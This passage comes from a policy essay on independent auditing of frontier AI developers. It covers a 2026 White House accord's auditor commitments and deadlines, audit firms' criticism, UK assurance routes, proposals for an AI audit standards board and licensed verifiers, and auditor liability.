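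This scheme is harder to apply to frontier developers. With six companies and perhaps a handful of capable auditors, a lottery would keep producing the same pairs. A randomly chosen auditor might also lack the skills for a particular model, or work for a rival. A second team could re-check narrow claims, such as the score on a named test, but no instrument measures whether a model could seriously help with a cyberattack. Two honest teams might disagree about that, so a disagreement would not show that either had been lenient.

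Gujarat also had a pollution limit and a regulator that received the reports and could shut plants down. Without similar consequences, more truthful AI audits might not change what companies do. Central payment is the easiest part to copy, because even six companies can pay into a fund and let an outside body choose the auditors. The companies would still control access to their systems unless a law or contract required them to grant it.

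### The White House accord

In September 2026, six companies promised to hire outside auditors without settling most of these questions. President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business, now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four commitments for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

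1. Internal controls will monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and models that hack into other systems.
2. An internal team will check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board will oversee this work, receive reports from the internal teams and both sets of auditors, and make sure the company fixes the problems.

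The fourth commitment resembles the American rule that puts independent directors in charge of the financial auditor, but it does not require the committee to choose the AI auditor or set the fee.

The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed.

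| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce how and when it will introduce technical safeguards | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for its internal controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet and check that it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

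Auditors have no deadline for finishing any of their work. A company must also hire its auditor a month before it must have standards for the controls, which is awkward because ISAE 3000 requires an auditor to decide whether the criteria are suitable before accepting the work. An auditor hired in December may have no criteria to assess, and those that arrive in January will be the company's own.

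The auditor's job is also unclear. The accord calls for an assessment of whether controls work, but the White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, has companies "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". If the auditor monitors safety, that monitoring becomes one of the controls that someone else should assess.

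The four commitments do not cover the level of assurance, the auditor's access or who pays. They provide for reports to the board committee but do not require the company to publish them. A company could therefore keep an adverse report private, or choose a new auditor the following year without explaining why.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) uses the same phrase to sum up the accord's terms. In July 2023, seven companies promised President Biden safeguards that included some outside oversight, but those commitments did not specify who would audit the technology, according to *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (PBS, 2023). The 2026 accord is more specific about what the auditor should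 examine and, since December, about when to hire one, but it still doesn't define who is qualified.

#### Criticism from two audit firms

Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomed the accord but objected that it does not define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality.

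In one of Desai's examples, an evaluator agrees to a narrow scope, tests some safety controls and issues a favourable report. If the evaluator helped design those controls, it has reviewed its own work. If the scope left out major risks, customers may take the report as approval of the whole system. In another example, the evaluator finds a serious security weakness, and the developer disputes it or tries to narrow the scope. The evaluator must still be able to report the finding.

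Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their business relationships before work begins, published methods and independent reviews of their work. Reports should state what the assessor examined and what they left out. Desai also warns that if the process costs too much, smaller developers will go without it.

Patrick Sullivan makes a related argument in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), calling for rules for auditors under the accord. He argues that a credible market protects the public and stops careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Sullivan is a vice president at A-LIGN, which sells audits against SOC 2 and ISO 42001 (A-LIGN, *Patrick Sullivan*).

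Schellman and A-LIGN could both gain from the rules their executives recommend. If the White House required accreditation, firms that already had it would have an advantage, and a nonprofit such as METR might have to spend months qualifying or leave the work to others. This potential gain is a reason to question the details of a qualification rule, but anyone can check Desai's main complaint by reading the accord. Rules on conflicts of interest and scope would also bind both companies.

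### The UK's three routes

The UK government has started with the quality of auditors. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which contributed about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. It found the quality of their services unclear. Certificates in AI assurance skills existed, but no UKAS-accredited organisation issued them. The government considered three ways to improve quality.

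| Route | What it checks | Main benefit | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | A person's skills and knowledge | Firms can show that their staff are qualified | Depends on training courses and an agreed scope for the profession |
| Process certification | A method, such as a firm's bias audit | Different firms' work becomes more consistent | Slow, expensive and hard to update |
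| Accreditation | A firm's competence and impartiality | Buyers can recognise a credible firm | Few suitable standards exist |

The government chose to begin with people, probably AI auditors first, because it judged the market too immature for the other two routes. Certifying a process can suggest that experts agree on a method when they do not. It can also be slow. Certification under an international scheme for cybersecurity products took six months to a year on average, and many firms stayed out because of the cost.

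The UK AI Assurance Consortium, launched in June 2026, is developing the foundations for a profession. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) lists its first-year tasks as a voluntary code of ethics, a framework of skills for different roles, and a map of the information that auditors need from clients. BCS, the professional body for computing, chairs the consortium, and techUK, a trade association, leads its industry advisory group.

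Both have possible conflicts of interest. BCS already offers a certificate in building AI ethically and had called for a register of AI assurance professionals. The industry group represents companies that build and buy AI, and future auditors will examine those companies. Their knowledge is useful, particularly on what information a company can share safely, but a code of ethics written mainly by auditors and their clients might be lenient on both.

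None of the three routes changes who hires the auditor. An auditor who is certified, works at an accredited firm and uses a certified method could still lose the vendor's business by reporting a ratio of 78%. A professional body can discourage dishonesty if it can expel members, but it has little power over auditors who never joined if its code is voluntary.

### An AI Audit Standards Board

*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) calls for a permanent body to write and update the rules for AI audits. The paper distinguishes these rules from standards for AI systems. For example, a system standard might limit the bias a hiring tool may show, while an audit standard might specify how an auditor should measure that bias.

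They argue that a fixed set of rules would go out of date too quickly. ChatGPT acquired new underlying models, image recognition and image generation in less than a year, so an audit standard written for its first version would have missed much of what it could do by the end of 2023. Competing standards add to the problem because nobody has the authority to say which ones are obsolete. A board could revise its rules continually, with developers, auditors, regulators and the people AI affects taking part.

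Manheim and colleagues do not trust the industry to oversee itself. They compare a developer that relies on its own checks to a business that refuses an outside audit because it has already reviewed its own accounts. They also worry that the Frontier Model Forum, a group founded by AI developers, could let companies keep control of the standards. Under the accord, the task force and the companies will communicate through this forum, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026).

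Two recommendations from Manheim and colleagues would directly address gaps in the accord. One is to make public the confidentiality agreements that auditors often have to sign, so that readers know what an auditor was not allowed to say. A single auditor negotiating with a developer may be too weak to insist on this, but a board could require it of everyone.

They also want auditors to report faults that the company fixed during the audit. Suppose an auditor finds that the hiring tool rejects applications from one region by mistake, and the vendor corrects it that afternoon. A report that described only the repaired tool would hide that the vendor's own checks had missed the problem. Developers often use outside testing to find and fix faults, which improves the product but gives the public little information about how reliable the developer is. A vendor might respond by showing auditors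 less, so the rule would work better if auditors also had a right of access.

Manheim and colleagues think an audit can uncover failures without imposing a pass mark. An auditor might establish that a developer trained a model on copyrighted books and leave lawmakers to decide whether that is acceptable. This keeps auditors out of political decisions, but the board's work would have limited effect unless a regulator or a buyer acted on the reports. The board would also need protection from its own industry, since, as Manheim and colleagues acknowledge, companies have captured regulators elsewhere.

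### Licensed verifiers or government assessors

Another proposal would have the state license private companies to check AI developers. In the usual version, the government decides what outcomes it wants, such as an acceptable level of risk, and the licensed companies, called independent verification organisations, determine whether developers achieve them. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) sets out a similar scheme, in which regulated companies must buy oversight from a licensed private regulator of their choice. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which such a regulator would oversee.

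Competition could encourage verifiers to invent better tests, and the government could revoke a verifier's licence. But if developers choose their verifier, they can pick a lenient one. The government would have to measure how well each verifier's developers perform, which is difficult for rare disasters because a verifier that approved a dangerous model might have a perfect record until the model caused harm.

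Virginia's study of whether such organisations could verify AI models was due in November 2026. Studying this before issuing licences is sensible, since one question is whether anyone can measure the risks well enough to compare verifiers. Illinois moved faster, but Bramwell (2026) points out in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the state's AI safety law requires an audit by a profession that does not yet exist.

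There are so few frontier developers that the government could assess them itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a framework that assumes a new industry of private assessors. The paper suggests that, for roughly five companies, government assessment could be faster and more independent. Government staff would not depend on developers' fees, but they would answer to politicians who may want the industry to grow quickly.

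Government assessment also needs enough staff. The same framework would have CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. If CAISI were understaffed, models could therefore be released before their evaluations were finished, and the public might still assume that the government had checked them.

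### Few people can do the whole job

All of these proposals need people who understand both auditing and AI. Desai divides the work between technical evaluators, who know how models behave and how attackers exploit them, and assurance professionals, who know how to test a company's controls and weigh evidence. Working alone, a skilled model tester may not know how to spot a conflict of interest, and an experienced accountant may not notice that a test was too easy for the model.

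The UK government's research with the Alan Turing Institute found that AI auditors need to judge a system's effects on society and know the sector they work in. Firms mostly train their own staff because outside courses are expensive or of little practical use. About 12,500 people work in the UK's AI assurance market, but techUK reports a shortage of people with the right mix of skills and no agreed description of that mix.

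The scarcest experts often work at the companies being audited. NTIA's *Ecosystem requirements*, part of its AI accountability report, cites an AI company's observation that talent is concentrated in private labs, which leaves less for independent evaluation. Auditors may therefore have to hire former employees of the developers they examine, or may lose staff to those developers. Even METR's small team at Anthropic included someone who had turned down a job there.

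Barring anyone who had worked for a developer in the past two years from auditing it would make the audit look more independent, but it would also exclude some of the people best able to find a hidden problem. That drawback would be greater in AI than in accounting. A mixed team is a reasonable compromise. Former employees could suggest where to look and help design tests, while people without ties to the company would decide what to conclude. ISAE 3000 already lets auditors use outside experts, but the lead auditor would still need to know enough about AI to challenge them.

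### Liability for a false opinion

Auditors would also have more reason to be careful if people could sue them for a bad opinion. In finance, this right is limited. A company can usually sue its own auditor for negligent work, but in 1990 Britain's highest court held in Caparo v Dickman that auditors did not owe a duty of care to investors who relied on a company's yearly accounts to buy its shares. American law gives more protection to people who buy newly issued shares. They can sue an auditor over false accounts in the offering documents, and the auditor has to show that it made a reasonable investigation.

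A rejected job applicant would probably have a weak claim against the hiring tool's auditor. The applicant did not hire the auditor, may not be an intended user of the report, and may never have seen it. Lawmakers could change this by specifying whom an AI auditor owes a duty to and what counts as careful work.

Liability would help most where someone can later show that the opinion was false or the work careless. If an auditor certified the 83% without opening the logs, a court could compare the report with the records. A court would find it much harder to decide whether an auditor should have predicted that a model would help with a new kind of attack. Auditors who could be held liable for failing to predict this might refuse the work, charge far more or disclaim their conclusions, as several did under the Digital Services Act when a regulator might have contradicted them.

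Large damages could also destroy the few competent auditors. After Andersen collapsed, most of the world's biggest companies could choose from four major audit firms instead of five. AI auditing has fewer specialists, and a small nonprofit could not survive one large judgment. A law could require auditors to carry insurance and could cap damages for honest mistakes, while leaving auditors fully liable for reckless or dishonest opinions. Because insurers would pay for audit failures, they would have a reason to check the auditors' methods.

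Developers need to stay liable too. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 offered a legal defence against some claims for injury or damage to developers with a certificate from an approved private body. Such a defence makes certificates more attractive but also gives developers a stronger reason to find a lenient certifier. The Institute for Security and Technology instead describes liability for severe harms, with no blanket exemption, as the backstop for the framework it reviewed.

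Under the accord, an injured person might not even get to argue about the auditor's duty. If the report goes only to a board committee, outsiders will not have relied on it and may not know what the auditor concluded.
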